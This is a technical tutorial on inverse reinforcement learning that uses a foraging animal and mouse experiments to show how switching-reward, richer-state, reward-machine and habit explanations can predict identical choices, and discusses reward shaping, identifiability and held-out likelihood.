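# How to test whether behaviour comes from switching rewards, memory or non-Markovian rewards

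## The rival explanations and what each one claims

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from the observed behaviour of a demonstrator, which may be an animal, a person or a program. It looks for rewards that would make the demonstrator's choices reasonable. Researchers have applied IRL to pigeons in flocks, shearwaters on migration and nematode worms in a temperature gradient, as Ke, Wu and colleagues (2025) describe in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency*. Those studies assumed that a single reward function governs all of an animal's behaviour.

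Over a long recording, that assumption soon looks doubtful. A mouse at a fork in a maze turns towards water, then ten minutes later towards its nest, though nothing the analyst recorded about the fork has changed. The mouse may now want something else. Or its wants may be the same, but its thirst or the water port has changed in a way the analyst left out. Or it may value a sequence, such as drinking and then going home, so that the value of each stop depends on the stops before it. A sceptic could also explain the behaviour as habit, without referring to wants.

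These explanations differ in how they describe the animal and in what they predict it would do under other conditions. They can make identical predictions about the recorded choices, so the definitions need some care.

### States, rewards and hidden modes

A Markov decision process consists of a set of states s, a set of actions a, the probability P(s′|s,a) of reaching state s′ after action a in state s, a reward r(s,a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The Markov condition is that, once the present state and action are known, the earlier past adds nothing to the prediction of the next state or the reward. Whether the condition holds depends on what the analyst includes in the state. If the analyst leaves out thirst, for example, an animal whose behaviour is Markovian when thirst is included will appear to be influenced by its past.

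A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. Its quality depends on the long-run value Q(s,a), which is the reward for taking action a now plus the discounted value of everything that follows. Real demonstrators do not always take the best action, so most IRL models assume a soft-optimal policy, in which better actions are exponentially more likely:

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)/α) / Σ exp(Q(s,a′)/α), summed over all actions a′

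The temperature α sets the amount of noise; it equals 1 in all the examples here. With two actions, only the gap between their values matters. A gap of zero gives a coin toss, and a gap of ln 9, about 2.2, gives odds of nine to one. To find the values, Ke and colleagues start from a guess and apply one update again and again:

Q(s,a) ← r(s,a) + γ · E[ α ln Σ exp(Q(s′,a′)/α) ]

The logarithm of the sum is a smoothed version of the value of the best next action. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics* (2016) traces this kind of soft value iteration to 2010 work by Ziebart and colleagues. Some other models use a plain maximum at that step.

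IRL works backwards from choices to r. The answer is never unique. For instance, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) describes how Ng and Russell, in one of the earliest treatments of the problem, exposed this ambiguity by characterising all the rewards that make a given policy optimal.

The last tool is the hidden Markov model, which explains a sequence of observations by an unobserved variable. This variable takes one of a few values and moves between them with fixed probabilities, and its current value determines the probability of each observation. When a demonstrator's rewards switch, the hidden variable is the mode, which specifies the reward function in force, and the observations are the demonstrator's actions. The analyst fits the model by expectation-maximisation (EM), which alternates between two stages.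 The first takes provisional rewards and computes the probability of each mode at each time step, using a forward and a backward pass over the record. The second refits each mode's reward, weighting every action by the probability that the mode was active.

### A forager with two places to go

Suppose a forager stands at a junction where one arm leads to a water port and the other leads home. After each visit it returns to the junction, where it has a 0.9 probability of choosing the place it did not just visit. Part of the record might be port, home, port, home, home, port, home.

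If a model has a single state, "at the junction", and a single fixed reward, it gives the same choice probability on every trip, and the best-fitting value is one half. This matches the long-run share of visits to each place but not their order. It implies that the forager alternates on half of its trips, when it actually alternates on nine in ten. Some variable must therefore carry information from one trip to the next, and the rival explanations differ over what that variable is.

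### Where each account puts the extra variable

In the switching-reward account, the hidden variable determines the demonstrator's motive. The demonstrator has several Markovian rewards over the states that the analyst recorded, and the hidden mode z selects one of them at a time. In open-loop switching, the next mode depends only on the present mode, with probability P(z′|z). In closed-loop switching, it also depends on the visited states. Ke and colleagues write this probability as P(z′|z,s) and give the example of a mouse that is likely to look for another goal when it has just drunk and is still near the port.

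In the open-loop explanation, the forager has a water mode and a home mode. The mode flips before each trip with probability 0.9, and the forager goes where the mode points. The value gap within each mode has to be large, because a forager that obeyed its mode on only nine trips in ten would alternate on about 76% of trips, as its lapses would add to the irregularity of the flips. In the closed-loop explanation, the place last visited sets the mode. A visit to the port leaves the forager in home mode with probability 0.9 and in water mode with probability 0.1, and a visit home does the reverse. The probabilities are the same as in the open-loop explanation, but the visit now influences the next mode. If a blocked arm forced a water-seeking forager to go home instead, its next mode would depend on the visit home, whereas an open-loop mode would still flip with probability 0.9 wherever the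 forager went.

The richer-state account leaves the motive alone. There is one fixed Markovian reward, over a state (s,x) that includes a variable x missing from the analyst's notes. It can be a fact about the world, such as whether a port is full, a condition of the body, such as thirst, or something in the agent's memory. For the forager, let each place hold something worth having and, once emptied, stay empty until the forager has visited the other. A stocked place is worth g and an empty one nothing. Whichever arm the forager takes, it will next stand at the junction with one place stocked and the other empty, so the future has the same value V in both cases:

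Q(stocked place) = g + γV

Q(empty place) = γV

The gap is g, and g = ln 9 produces the observed 0.9. This forager's preferences never change. It repeats itself on one trip in ten because of decision noise, whereas in the switching explanations those repeats come from how the mode moves.

A real experiment resembles the empty-place story. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026) reanalyses recordings of ten water-restricted mice that explored a 127-node labyrinth in darkness for seven hours. The maze's water port gave water at most once every 90 seconds. A mouse that walks away after drinking may have changed its goal, or it may have the same goal and be leaving because the port will stay dry for the next 90 seconds.

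A non-Markovian reward depends on the history of states and actions as well as the current ones, so the extra variable is in the reward rule. Both of the forager's places are now always full, but the forager values variety, so it earns ln 9 for going to the place it did not visit last and nothing for repeating a visit. The two equations above still hold, with "other place" replacing "stocked place" and "same place" replacing "empty place", and the probability is still 0.9.

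A reward could depend on the past in any way, so modellers usually restrict it to a reward machine, a finite automaton that reads events and sets the reward. Topper, Velasquez and Atia (2024), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards*, define a reward machine by a finite set of machine states with a starting state, a rule for which machine state follows each event, and a rule for the reward each event earns. Two machine states, "last at the port" and "last at home", are enough for the forager. In one of the paper's test worlds, the demonstrator has to deliver a cup of coffee to an office, and reaching the office earns a reward only if it has already picked up the coffee.

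The fourth account is a bare history-dependent policy, a rule π(a|h) that maps the past h to choice probabilities. Here the rule is to go home with probability 0.9 after the port, and to go to the port with probability 0.9 after home. The account assumes nothing about reward or where the extra variable sits, so any mechanism that stores the last visit is compatible with it. It serves as the null hypothesis for the other accounts. Each of them implies some rule of this form once its hidden variables are averaged out, so a model with a reward is justified only if it can do something the bare rule cannot. Ke and colleagues describe a case where the two are hard to tell apart. If every action leads with certainty to its own distinct next state, a switching-reward model without history dependence makes the same kind of prediction as an autoregressive hidden Markov model, a standard tool for dividing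 recordings of animals into segments. The autoregressive model copies the policy of each segment without estimating a reward.

| Account | Extra variable | Forager's story | Source of the repeat visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching reward, open-loop | Motive, changing by itself | The mode flips with probability 0.9 | The mode fails to flip |
| Switching reward, closed-loop | Motive, changed by what the agent visits | The last place visited sets the mode | The visit fails to change the goal |
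| Richer state, fixed reward | World, body or memory | A place stays empty until the forager visits the other | Noisy choice, gap ln 9 |
| Non-Markovian reward | Reward rule | Alternating is worth ln 9 | Noisy choice, gap ln 9 |
| History-dependent policy | Unspecified | Habit | Built into the habit |

The formalism does little to separate these explanations. Topper and colleagues combine the states of the world with the states of the reward machine, which gives an ordinary Markov decision process in which reward depends only on the current pair of states. Formally, then, a reward machine is a richer state. The explanations differ in what the added component represents.

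*Learning Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues, 2021) shows that the same automaton can serve both purposes. In its example, a button makes a cookie appear at random in one of two rooms, and the agent sees only the room it is in. The paper presents three machines that give the same reward, 1 for eating a cookie and 0 otherwise. One provides no useful memory, another records enough for the agent to act optimally, and the most detailed one tracks whether a cookie exists and where it is. The additional states in this example record facts about the world, and the reward still depends only on whether the agent eats a cookie.

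*An Environment Model for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Choi, Yeung and Zhang, 1999) introduced the hidden-mode Markov decision process to describe an environment that changes between a few regimes. Ke and colleagues use a process of the same name but place the modes inside the animal. A fitted mode sequence doesn't show whether the modes belong to the environment or the animal. The effect of refilling the port, or of giving the animal a drink before it sets out, would distinguish the two.

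### What successive models let vary

Switching-reward models relaxed the assumption of a single fixed reward in stages. Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues (2011), in *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions*, let the reward differ between trajectories, as when a driver goes to the shops one day and rushes to a meeting the next. Their EM procedure clusters the trajectories and gives each cluster one reward, so the reward never changes within a trajectory. Surana and Srivastava (2014), in *Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Switched Markov Decision Processes*, allowed it to change within a trajectory, using a prior that leaves the number of modes open and favours staying in the current one. Nguyen, Low and Jaillet (2015), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Locally Consistent Reward Functions*, introduced closed-loop switching, in which the probability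 of a switch depends on the state, about ten years before Ke and colleagues used it. Their example was a driver who leaves the highway when an electronic toll comes into effect.

In *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022) replaced discrete modes with a reward that is a weighted sum of a few maps of the environment, with weights that drift smoothly over time. Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation*, returned to discrete goals governed by an open-loop Markov chain, although they tested the method on a simulated agent with closed-loop behaviour, which had a 30% chance of changing its policy whenever it ran into a barrier. In the full model of Ke and colleagues, switches depend on the current state and the reward within each mode can depend on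 the last L states. The model therefore belongs to both the switching and the non-Markovian accounts, and the good fit they report cannot by itself favour either one. The number of states also grows quickly with L. Sheng and colleagues note that with L = 2, a labyrinth of 127 nodes has 16,129 augmented states. They instead feed the history to a small recurrent network, which outputs the probability of each mode. They checked this model on a simulated agent with a hidden frustration counter, whose chance of giving up rose by 15 percentage points with every barrier it met, up to 90%.

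Topper and colleagues instead use a single reward rule with a memory. Earlier methods for learning reward machines needed to observe the rewards, but theirs needs only behaviour. It runs the recorded events through a candidate machine to attach a machine state to every action. It then computes how probable those actions are for a soft-optimal agent in the combined process, and multiplies this by a prior that favours simple machines, in which most events give no reward and leave the machine state unchanged. Simulated annealing, a random search, proposes changes to the machine, large at first and smaller later, and keeps the best candidate it finds.

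In three small gridworlds, the policy computed from the inferred machine earned at least as much true reward as the demonstrator: 1.0 for both in a recharging task, 0.68 against the demonstrator's 0.55 in the coffee task, and 2.0 against 1.37 in a variant with weak and strong coffee. It could earn more because the demonstrator's choices were noisy. The analyst must supply the number of machine states and the list of possible rewards in advance, which would be hard to know for an animal. The demonstrators also all had reward machines. Topper and colleagues did not try the method on a demonstrator whose motives switched, or fit a switching model to the same data, so the results don't yet show whether the method can distinguish a reward machine from switching motives.

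### Planning for one goal or across the change

The two branches also differ in how far the demonstrator sees ahead. Ke and colleagues compute the values for each mode from that mode's reward alone:

Q_z(s,a) = r_z(s,a) + γ · E[V_z(s′)]

Here V_z(s′) is the soft value of the next state, with the same z as on the left-hand side. An animal in water mode therefore plans as if it would seek water forever and does not anticipate any switch. Zhu and colleagues also solve each mode separately, as do Sheng and colleagues. Nguyen and colleagues explicitly defend this practice, arguing that the agent often doesn't know the conditions that trigger a switch, such as the toll, until it meets them, so it cannot include them in its plans. Instead, it works out one policy per reward beforehand and switches between policies on the road.

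An agent with a reward machine plans across the change, because the future term in its values uses the updated machine state y′:

Q(s,y,a) = r(s,y,a) + γ · E[V(s′,y′)]

On its way to the coffee, the agent already anticipates going to the office. One could give a switching agent the same foresight by averaging its future value over the possible next modes. But z would then be one more component of the state under a single fixed reward, which is the richer-state account. Nguyen and colleagues similarly point out that their problem would reduce to ordinary IRL with one reward if the agent could foresee its switches.

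Foresight can show in behaviour. Suppose the forager has a second water port and can walk straight home from either one. Both ports are one step from the junction and give the same water, but the first is one step from home and the second is three. A forager in water mode that plans as if the mode were permanent has no reason to prefer either, so it picks each half the time. A forager that knows it will want to go home next has a reason to prefer the first. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 5 for arriving home, and nothing counted after that, the first port is worth 5 × (0.9 − 0.9³), or about 0.86, more than the second, and the forager picks it on roughly 70% of trips.

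In the original example, with one port and one home, foresight makes no difference. Both arms lead back to the same junction with an equally good future, so their values differ only in the immediate reward, and both kinds of planner alternate nine times in ten.

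## Why different explanations can predict exactly the same actions

The forager alternates nine times in ten under every account. This agreement extends beyond the two-place example because an analyst can rewrite a model from one account as a model from another without changing the probability of any action. Three conversions are enough to connect all the accounts. Below, h is the record up to the present choice: the states visited, the actions taken and the current state s.

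### Averaging out the hidden mode

A switching-reward model has one policy per mode, π_z(a|s), and the analyst never observes z. The model's prediction for the next action is therefore an average over the modes, weighted by the probability of each mode given the record:

P(a|h) = Σ P(z|h) · π_z(a|s), summed over all modes z

The analyst can compute the weights from the record alone. After seeing action a in state s, the analyst raises the weight of the modes that made a likely, then applies the switching rule:

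P(z′|h′) = Σ P(z|h) · π_z(a|s) · P(z′|z,s) / Σ P(z|h) · π_z(a|s)

Both sums run over z. The world's transition probabilities are the same in every mode, so they cancel. Every switching model, open-loop or closed-loop, therefore yields a history-dependent policy that gives each record the same probability as the model does.

If the open-loop forager always obeys its mode and has just been to the port, it must have been in water mode, so the weight on water is 1. The mode then flips with probability 0.9, which leaves a weight of 0.9 on home and 0.1 on water. The probability of going home next is therefore 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. A habit of going home nine times in ten after visiting the port gives the same prediction without any modes.

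### Folding the reward machine into the state

Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025), in *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies*, write out in full the combined process that Topper and colleagues use. Each world state s has a label L(s), such as "port" or "home". When the demonstrator arrives at s′, the machine reads L(s′), moves from its state y to δ(y,L(s′)), and pays a reward ρ(y,L(s′)). For the pair (s,y) this gives

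P(s′,y′|s,y,a) = P(s′|s,a) if y′ = δ(y,L(s′)), and 0 otherwise

r(s,y,s′) = ρ(y,L(s′))

Neither line depends on how the demonstrator reached the pair (s,y), so the Markov condition holds and ordinary planning produces a soft-optimal policy π(a|s,y). The events so far determine y, so this policy also maps past events to choice probabilities.

For the forager, the machine state "last at the port" plays the same role as the state of the world "port empty, home stocked". An analyst who fitted both models would get the same table of numbers under different headings.

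### Turning a habit into a reward

The remaining conversion starts from a rule with no reward in it. Take any history-dependent policy π(a|h) that gives every action a positive probability. Treat the whole history as the state, set the temperature to 1, and define the reward as

r(h,a) = ln π(a|h)

Now guess that Q(h,a) also equals ln π(a|h). The smoothed value of the best next action is then

ln Σ exp(ln π(a′|h′)) = ln Σ π(a′|h′) = ln 1 = 0

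whatever the next history h′ turns out to be. The soft update adds γ times zero to the reward, which returns the guess. The soft-optimal choice probabilities are exp(Q), and these equal π(a|h). The habit is therefore soft-optimal for this reward. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that the soft update has only one bounded solution, so no rival solution exists as long as the habit's probabilities stay above some positive floor. An action with zero probability would need an infinitely bad reward.

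With a reward built in this way, the value of the future is zero after every history, however the world responds to actions, so the demonstrator never gains anything by planning. In a new environment, the reward makes the same prediction as the habit wherever the habit makes one. Such a reward exists for every habit with positive probabilities, so claiming that some reward explains the behaviour adds nothing to describing the habit. A reward explanation adds something only when the analyst restricts the form of the reward, for instance by letting it depend on places but not on whole histories, or by allowing a machine with only two states.

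### The forager's record under each account

The forager's record has five alternations and one repeat: port, home, port, home, home, port, home. If the first visit is a coin toss, the probability of the record is 0.5 × 0.9⁵ × 0.1, or about 0.03. The richer-state, non-Markovian and habit accounts give this number directly, because each assigns probability 0.9 to alternating and 0.1 to repeating.

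The closed-loop account also predicts an alternation rate of 0.9, even if the forager sometimes acts against its current goal. If it lapses in this way on 2% of trips, the rate is still 0.9 when each visit changes the goal with probability 0.917, since 0.917 × 0.98 + 0.083 × 0.02 ≈ 0.9. The goal depends only on the last place visited, so earlier visits have no influence. The open-loop account matches this behaviour exactly only in the limit of no lapses.

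Over a long record the average log probability per choice is

0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1 ≈ −0.325 nats

where a nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms. The model with no memory scores ln 0.5, or −0.693. That difference builds up fast: 20 choices typically give odds of more than 1,500 to one against the model with no memory. Between any two of the accounts with memory, each choice multiplies the Bayes factor by 1, and it stays at 1 after ten choices or ten million.

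This calculation fixes the parameters in advance. If the analyst has to learn them, the Bayes factor averages over each model's prior, and the priors may differ. Suppose the habit model has a uniform prior on the probability of alternating, and the reward model has a standard normal prior on the value gap. If the forager alternates nine times in ten, the Bayes factor levels off at about 2.5 in favour of the habit model as data accumulate, because the uniform prior puts 2.5 times as much density near 0.9. This ratio comes from the analyst's choice of priors and is not evidence about whether the forager acts from a reward.

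### Reward shaping

Suppose the analyst has somehow settled on one account and one set of states. The reward still has a good deal of freedom, because of a transformation that Ng and colleagues introduced in 1999 under the name of reward shaping. Choose any bounded function Φ(s), the potential, and form a new reward:

r̃(s,a) = r(s,a) + Φ(s) − γ · E[Φ(s′)]

The new values are Q̃(s,a) = Q(s,a) + Φ(s). Raising every action value in the next state by Φ(s′) raises the smoothed maximum there by exactly Φ(s′). After discounting, this increase cancels the last term of the new reward, leaving Φ(s) added to the original value. Because Φ(s) is the same for every action in s, the differences between their values don't change, and neither do the choice probabilities.

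The new reward can look nothing like the old one. Start with the forager that earns ln 9, about 2.2, for alternating and zero for repeating. Let γ be 0.9, and let the potential be 5 when the forager was last at the port and zero when it was last at home. The shaped rewards are:

| Last place | Next trip | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Port | Home | 2.20 | 7.20 |
| Port | Port | 0 | 0.50 |
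| Home | Port | 2.20 | −2.30 |
| Home | Home | 0 | 0 |

A reader would conclude from the shaped column that the forager, once home, finds the port unpleasant and goes there only for the large reward it gets on returning, but from the original column that it simply likes variety. Both foragers alternate with probability 0.9 from either state.

When rewards depend on the state and the action, and the transition probabilities and discount factor are fixed, two rewards produce the same choice probabilities if and only if they differ by a shaping term. Kang credits this result to Magnac and Thesmar, who proved it in 2002 for dynamic discrete choice, the branch of econometrics that infers people's preferences from repeated decisions. More data from the same demonstrator in the same environment cannot distinguish between rewards that differ only by a shaping term. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement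 learning* gives the corresponding result for soft-optimal agents.

Econometricians address this by choosing an anchor action and setting its reward to zero in every state. The remaining rewards then follow uniquely from the choice probabilities, the transitions and the discount factor. Kang describes this as a normalisation because it excludes no pattern of behaviour, but the choice of anchor affects what the rewards appear to mean. Setting the reward for repeating a visit to zero makes the forager's reward for alternating ln 9. Setting the reward for going home to zero instead makes a trip to the port worth 4.17 after a visit home and −0.22 after a visit to the port. The analyst needs knowledge from outside the record to choose between these anchors, such as a good reason to think that home is worth nothing.

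The reward ln π from the habit conversion belongs to the same family. If a reward produces the behaviour and V(s) is the soft value of state s, shaping that reward with the potential −V(s) gives Q(s,a) − V(s), which equals ln π(a|s). For the forager, this is −0.105 for alternating and −2.303 for repeating, a gap of ln 9 as before. A single shaping step can therefore turn any reward that makes a policy soft-optimal into one that only restates the policy.

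*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) also lets the reward depend on the next state, so more reward functions fit the same behaviour. Moving reward among an action's possible outcomes doesn't change the predicted behaviour as long as the action's expected reward stays the same. If a port gives water on half of all visits, an animal that values a visit with water at 2 and one without at 0 behaves like an animal that values every visit at 1. When the analyst sees only trajectories, the rewards for transitions that the demonstrator can never reach can also take any value. Shaped rewards can predict different actions when the dynamics change, which is the basis of transfer tests.

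Randomness in choices also has more than one explanation. Econometric models assume that each option's value includes a private random shock and that people always choose the option with the highest total value. In entropy-regularised IRL, the agent earns a bonus for being unpredictable, so it randomises on purpose. Kang shows that the two assumptions lead to the same values and choice probabilities when the shocks follow a standard Gumbel distribution with mean zero and the bonus has unit weight. Under these conditions, the forager's repeat visits would look the same whether they came from random shocks or deliberate randomisation.

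### Which reward machines a policy can identify

With a reward machine, the machine's structure is also unknown. Shehab and colleagues ask how much of it an analyst could recover from perfect knowledge of behaviour. They describe behaviour with a prefix tree policy, which lists the action probabilities for each world state after each possible sequence of events. Two machines are policy-equivalent if their soft-optimal agents have the same prefix tree policy. The analyst can narrow the candidates to machines that are policy-equivalent to the true one, but cannot tell which of these is the true one.

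If the demonstrator acts differently in the same place after two different sequences of events, those sequences must have left the machine in different states. At the junction, for example, the forager's action probabilities after a port visit differ from those after a home visit, so the machine needs at least two states. The algorithm collects all such pairs and passes them to a SAT solver, a program that searches for an arrangement satisfying a list of logical constraints. The algorithm tries one state, then two, and so on until a machine fits. Standard IRL then fills in the rewards.

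With |S| world states and at most u machine states, event sequences of length up to |S| · u² are always enough to recover a policy-equivalent machine, though much shorter ones can be enough. In a 16-cell grid where the agent has to patrol four rooms in order, the bound for a four-state machine is 256 events, but sequences of up to six were enough to recover the true machine apart from the names of its states.

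The method did less well on a block-stacking task, in which the demonstrator had to build one configuration and then another without passing through a forbidden one. Success earned a reward of 1 at every step from then on. Passing through the forbidden configuration earned a single reward of 0.2 and nothing after that. After either outcome, actions no longer affected the reward, so the demonstrator acted at random. Shehab and colleagues found more than 1,000 machine structures with up to four states that were consistent with the policy. With a limit of three states, the algorithm returned a single smaller machine, again ignoring differences in state names.

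Preferring the smallest machine is a sensible convention, but here it picked the wrong structure, because the true machine had four states. Inferring different machine states from different behaviour also assumes that the demonstrator has a reward machine. Without that assumption, different behaviour at the junction shows only that something differs between the two visits, and a thirst level or an emptied port would explain it equally well. Shehab and colleagues also assume that the analyst knows the policy exactly, and they leave the case of finite records for later work.

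### Odds that never move

So far, each conversion has produced a model that matches the original on every record. In practice, a study cannot distinguish two models if they match on all the records it can produce. *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes* (Murjani and Patel, 2026) makes this weaker condition precise. Its models describe environments rather than demonstrators. The next observation depends on the history of actions and observations through the state of a finite automaton. The analyst wants to know which of two candidate models is right, using data collected under a fixed policy.

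One example is a freight planner who avoids a shipping lane for one period after each late delivery on it. In one model lateness carries over into the next period, and in the other it doesn't. The planner's records include that lane and many late deliveries, but never a shipment sent there just after a late one, so the two models agree on every shipment the planner makes.

Write L_M(h) for the probability that model M assigns to the observations in h, given the actions. Two models are equivalent relative to a policy if L_M(h) = L_M′(h) for every history that the policy can generate. Let the analyst start with prior weights w and w′. For any such history with nonzero probability,

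w · L_M(h) / (w′ · L_M′(h)) = w / w′

The posterior odds equal the prior odds at every sample size because the two models' likelihoods cancel. The condition on nonzero probability excludes histories that both models rule out, where the likelihood ratio would be 0/0. Murjani and Patel also ran simulations in four small environments, and the log Bayes factor was exactly zero in each environment for all ten random seeds.

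Data can cover every state of the automaton and still not help to distinguish two models. Consider a T-maze with two actions, "wait" and "run", where waiting produces the observation left or right with equal probability. In the cue model, the first observation is stored in memory, and running then produces the same observation again. The blind model has no memory, and running produces left or right at random. Suppose the policy always waits. Under the cue model, it enters the memory state for left half the time and the memory state for right the other half, so the data cover both. But every sequence of n observations has probability 1/2ⁿ under both models, so the data don't change the odds between them. Running after the first wait could distinguish them. Observing left after waiting and then right after running has probability 0 under the cue model and 1/4 under the blind model, so a single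 such history would rule out the cue model.

The result carries over to demonstrators if the roles are exchanged. Let x_t be the setting that the experimenter chooses on trial t, such as which ports hold water and which arms are open, and let a_t be the demonstrator's choice. For a model M of the demonstrator, define

L_M = Π P_M(a_t | x_1, …, x_t, a_1, …, a_(t−1)), multiplied over all trials

The probability of the complete record is L_M times the probability that the experimenter's procedure produces the recorded settings. The procedure may respond to earlier choices, but it must fix each setting x_t before the action a_t occurs. This second factor is then the same under both models and cancels from the odds. If the two models give equal L_M to every record that the procedure can produce, the data can never favour either model.

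If the experimenter never interferes with the forager's two places, thousands of visits to both can cover every memory state in the richer-state and non-Markovian accounts without changing the odds between them. The record lacks a trial in which the experimenter refills the emptied port and the forager can tell, which corresponds to "run" in the T-maze. With both places stocked, the richer-state forager is indifferent and goes home half the time, while the non-Markovian forager, which values variety, still goes home nine times in ten.

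The cancellation doesn't depend on automata, so the result about frozen odds applies to any pair of models, including recurrent networks and models with hidden modes. Checking whether two models are equivalent is harder, and Murjani and Patel's procedure for this requires finite automata. It starts both models in their initial states, lists every pair of states they can reach together, and compares their output probabilities at each pair for the inputs in use. If it finds no disagreement, the models are equivalent on records of any length. If it finds one, it returns the shortest route to a trial that would separate them. The amount of computation grows with the product of the two automata's sizes and doesn't depend on the length of the record.

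Reward machines with soft-optimal agents meet the requirements if there are finitely many settings and choices and the model fully specifies the probabilities. So do finite-state controllers, which choose actions according to an internal state that they update after each observation. *Decoding behavior with minimal and interpretable agent models* fits such controllers to the behaviour of mice. A switching model with lapses usually does not meet the requirements, because its weights P(z|h) can take a new value after almost every new record, so no finite list of states contains them all.

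### Three equivalent models of a mouse

Researchers analysing real behaviour have also found exact equivalence. The mice in that controller study choose between two side ports. One port gives water on 80% of visits and the other on 20%, and the ports have a 2% chance of swapping after each trial. To choose well, a mouse has to use recent outcomes to judge whether the ports have swapped.

Beron, Neufeld and colleagues (2022), in *Mice exhibit stochastic and efficient action switching during probabilistic decision making*, trained thirsty mice on a task of this type. The mice did not behave like an ideal observer that infers the better port by Bayes' rule in a hidden Markov model. Three other kinds of model did fit their behaviour: a logistic regression that predicts the next choice from past choices and outcomes, a reinforcement learner that keeps a value for each port, and a "sticky" version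 of Bayesian inference that tends to repeat the previous action despite the evidence. Beron and colleagues showed that these three models were mathematically equivalent.

A simplified pair of models makes it easier to see how this can happen. Suppose a learner moves the value of the chosen port a fraction η of the way towards the outcome, 1 for water and 0 for none, and lets the value of the other port decay by the same fraction. Let D be the value of the left port minus that of the right, and let c be +1 for a left choice and −1 for a right choice. After each trial with outcome r,

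D ← (1 − η) · D + η · c · r

If D starts at zero, repeated substitution turns it into a weighted sum of past rewarded choices, with weight η for the last trial, η(1 − η) for the one before, η(1 − η)² for the one before that, and so on. If the log odds of going left are a multiple of D plus a bonus for repeating the last choice, the model is also a logistic regression on the last choice and on past rewarded choices, whose weights shrink geometrically. Describing the animal as learning values therefore gives the same probability for every choice as describing it as weighting its recent past.

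The equivalence that Beron and colleagues found holds between particular formulas, not between all models called "reinforcement learning" and "inference". *Hidden state inference requires abstract contextual representations in ventral hippocampus*, another study of mice in a two-armed task, compares Q-learning agents that assume a single context with agents that infer which of two contexts they are in. The inference agents consistently described the mice's behaviour better and reproduced how past choices and outcomes affected the chance of switching, which the Q-learning agents did not. One therefore has to examine the update rules of two explanations before calling them equivalent or distinct.

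### Exact and near equivalence

Exactly equivalent models assign the same probability to every record, so more data of the same kind cannot distinguish them. Models that are only nearly equivalent can be distinguished with a long enough record. If the true model's log-likelihood is higher than its rival's by an average of d nats per choice, the log of the Bayes factor grows by about d with every choice. Because d can be very small, the record may need to be very long.

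The open-loop forager with lapses is a model of this kind. If it disobeys its mode on 2% of trips and its flip probability is raised to about 0.934, it still alternates on nine trips in ten, but its repeats come in clusters. For example, after visiting the port it may flip to home mode but go to the port again by mistake. Its mode then usually flips to water, and it goes to the port a third time. After a repeat, this forager alternates with probability 0.76, whereas a forager whose choice depends only on the last place visited alternates with probability 0.9 whether or not it has just repeated. The two models differ by about 0.009 nats per choice, so 500 choices would typically bring the odds to roughly 90 to one in favour of the correct one. If the forager lapses only once in 10,000 trips, reaching the same odds takes about 18 million choices. No animal will provide that many, so in practice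 the two models are as impossible to tell apart as if they were exactly equivalent.

Estimation error makes the distinction harder to apply. Murjani and Patel's comparison looks for exactly equal probabilities, but two estimates of the same probability almost never match exactly, so the comparison has to allow a tolerance. A suitable tolerance exists if the largest estimation error is less than a quarter of the smallest difference between truly different probabilities. In a family of simulated corridors where that difference was 0.5, 600 trajectories per model reduced the error to between 0.07 and 0.10, below the required 0.125. A difference of 0.05 would have required far more trajectories.

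Breaking a near-equivalence rules out only some versions of an explanation. If the forager's repeats do not cluster, the data rule out open-loop switching with 2% lapses, but not with rarer lapses. If the repeats do cluster, the data rule out every account in which only the last visit matters. Habit with a longer memory could still explain the clustering, because averaging out the modes produces a history-dependent policy that clusters its repeats in exactly the same way. A single history-based reward could also explain it, if the reward is the logarithm of that policy.

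## Held-out likelihood and what a better score shows

Near-equivalent models assign slightly different log probabilities to each choice. To look for such differences in real recordings, analysts usually fit each model to part of the data and compute its held-out log-likelihood on the rest. Extra parameters help a model fit the training choices, including their noise, but they improve the held-out score only if they capture patterns that recur in new choices.

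Ke and colleagues treat this score as a way to test hypotheses. They suggest that the version of their model with the highest test likelihood reflects the structure of the data most accurately. Whether that inference holds depends partly on how the analyst computes the score, and computing it takes some care when the mode is hidden.

### Forecasting a choice when the mode is hidden

For a switching-reward model, the analyst forecasts each choice by averaging over the hidden mode as before, with mode weights that use only what came before the choice. The analyst records the log of the probability the forecast gave to the actual choice, and only then updates the weights with that choice. Statisticians call this filtering. The logs add up to the log probability of the whole sequence of choices, because the probability of a sequence is the product of its one-step forecast probabilities. The forward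 pass that Ke and colleagues use for fitting computes the same quantity, apart from a factor for the environment's movements, which is the same for every model.

Take the open-loop forager that disobeys its mode on 2% of trips and whose mode flips with probability 0.934. For the record port, home, port, home, home, port, home, filtering gives:

| Trip | Choice | Weight on water mode before the trip | Forecast probability of the choice | Log |
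|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Port | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.69 |
| 2 | Home | 0.08 | 0.90 | −0.11 |
| 3 | Port | 0.93 | 0.92 | −0.09 |
| 4 | Home | 0.07 | 0.92 | −0.09 |
| 5 | Home | 0.93 | 0.08 | −2.47 |
| 6 | Port | 0.74 | 0.73 | −0.31 |
| 7 | Home | 0.07 | 0.91 | −0.09 |

The average is −0.55, and most of the loss comes from the repeat visit home on trip 5. The analyst makes the next forecast with less confidence than usual because they cannot tell whether the mode failed to switch or the forager acted against it.

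Fitting uses a different estimate of the mode. The EM procedures of Ke and colleagues and of Zhu and colleagues base it on the whole trajectory, including the current action and all later ones. These smoothed weights suit fitting and segmentation, but they make a forecast invalid because they already use the action being forecast. With them, the seven choices above would average about −0.03, although even an analyst with the true model could not forecast this forager better than about −0.32 per choice in the long run.

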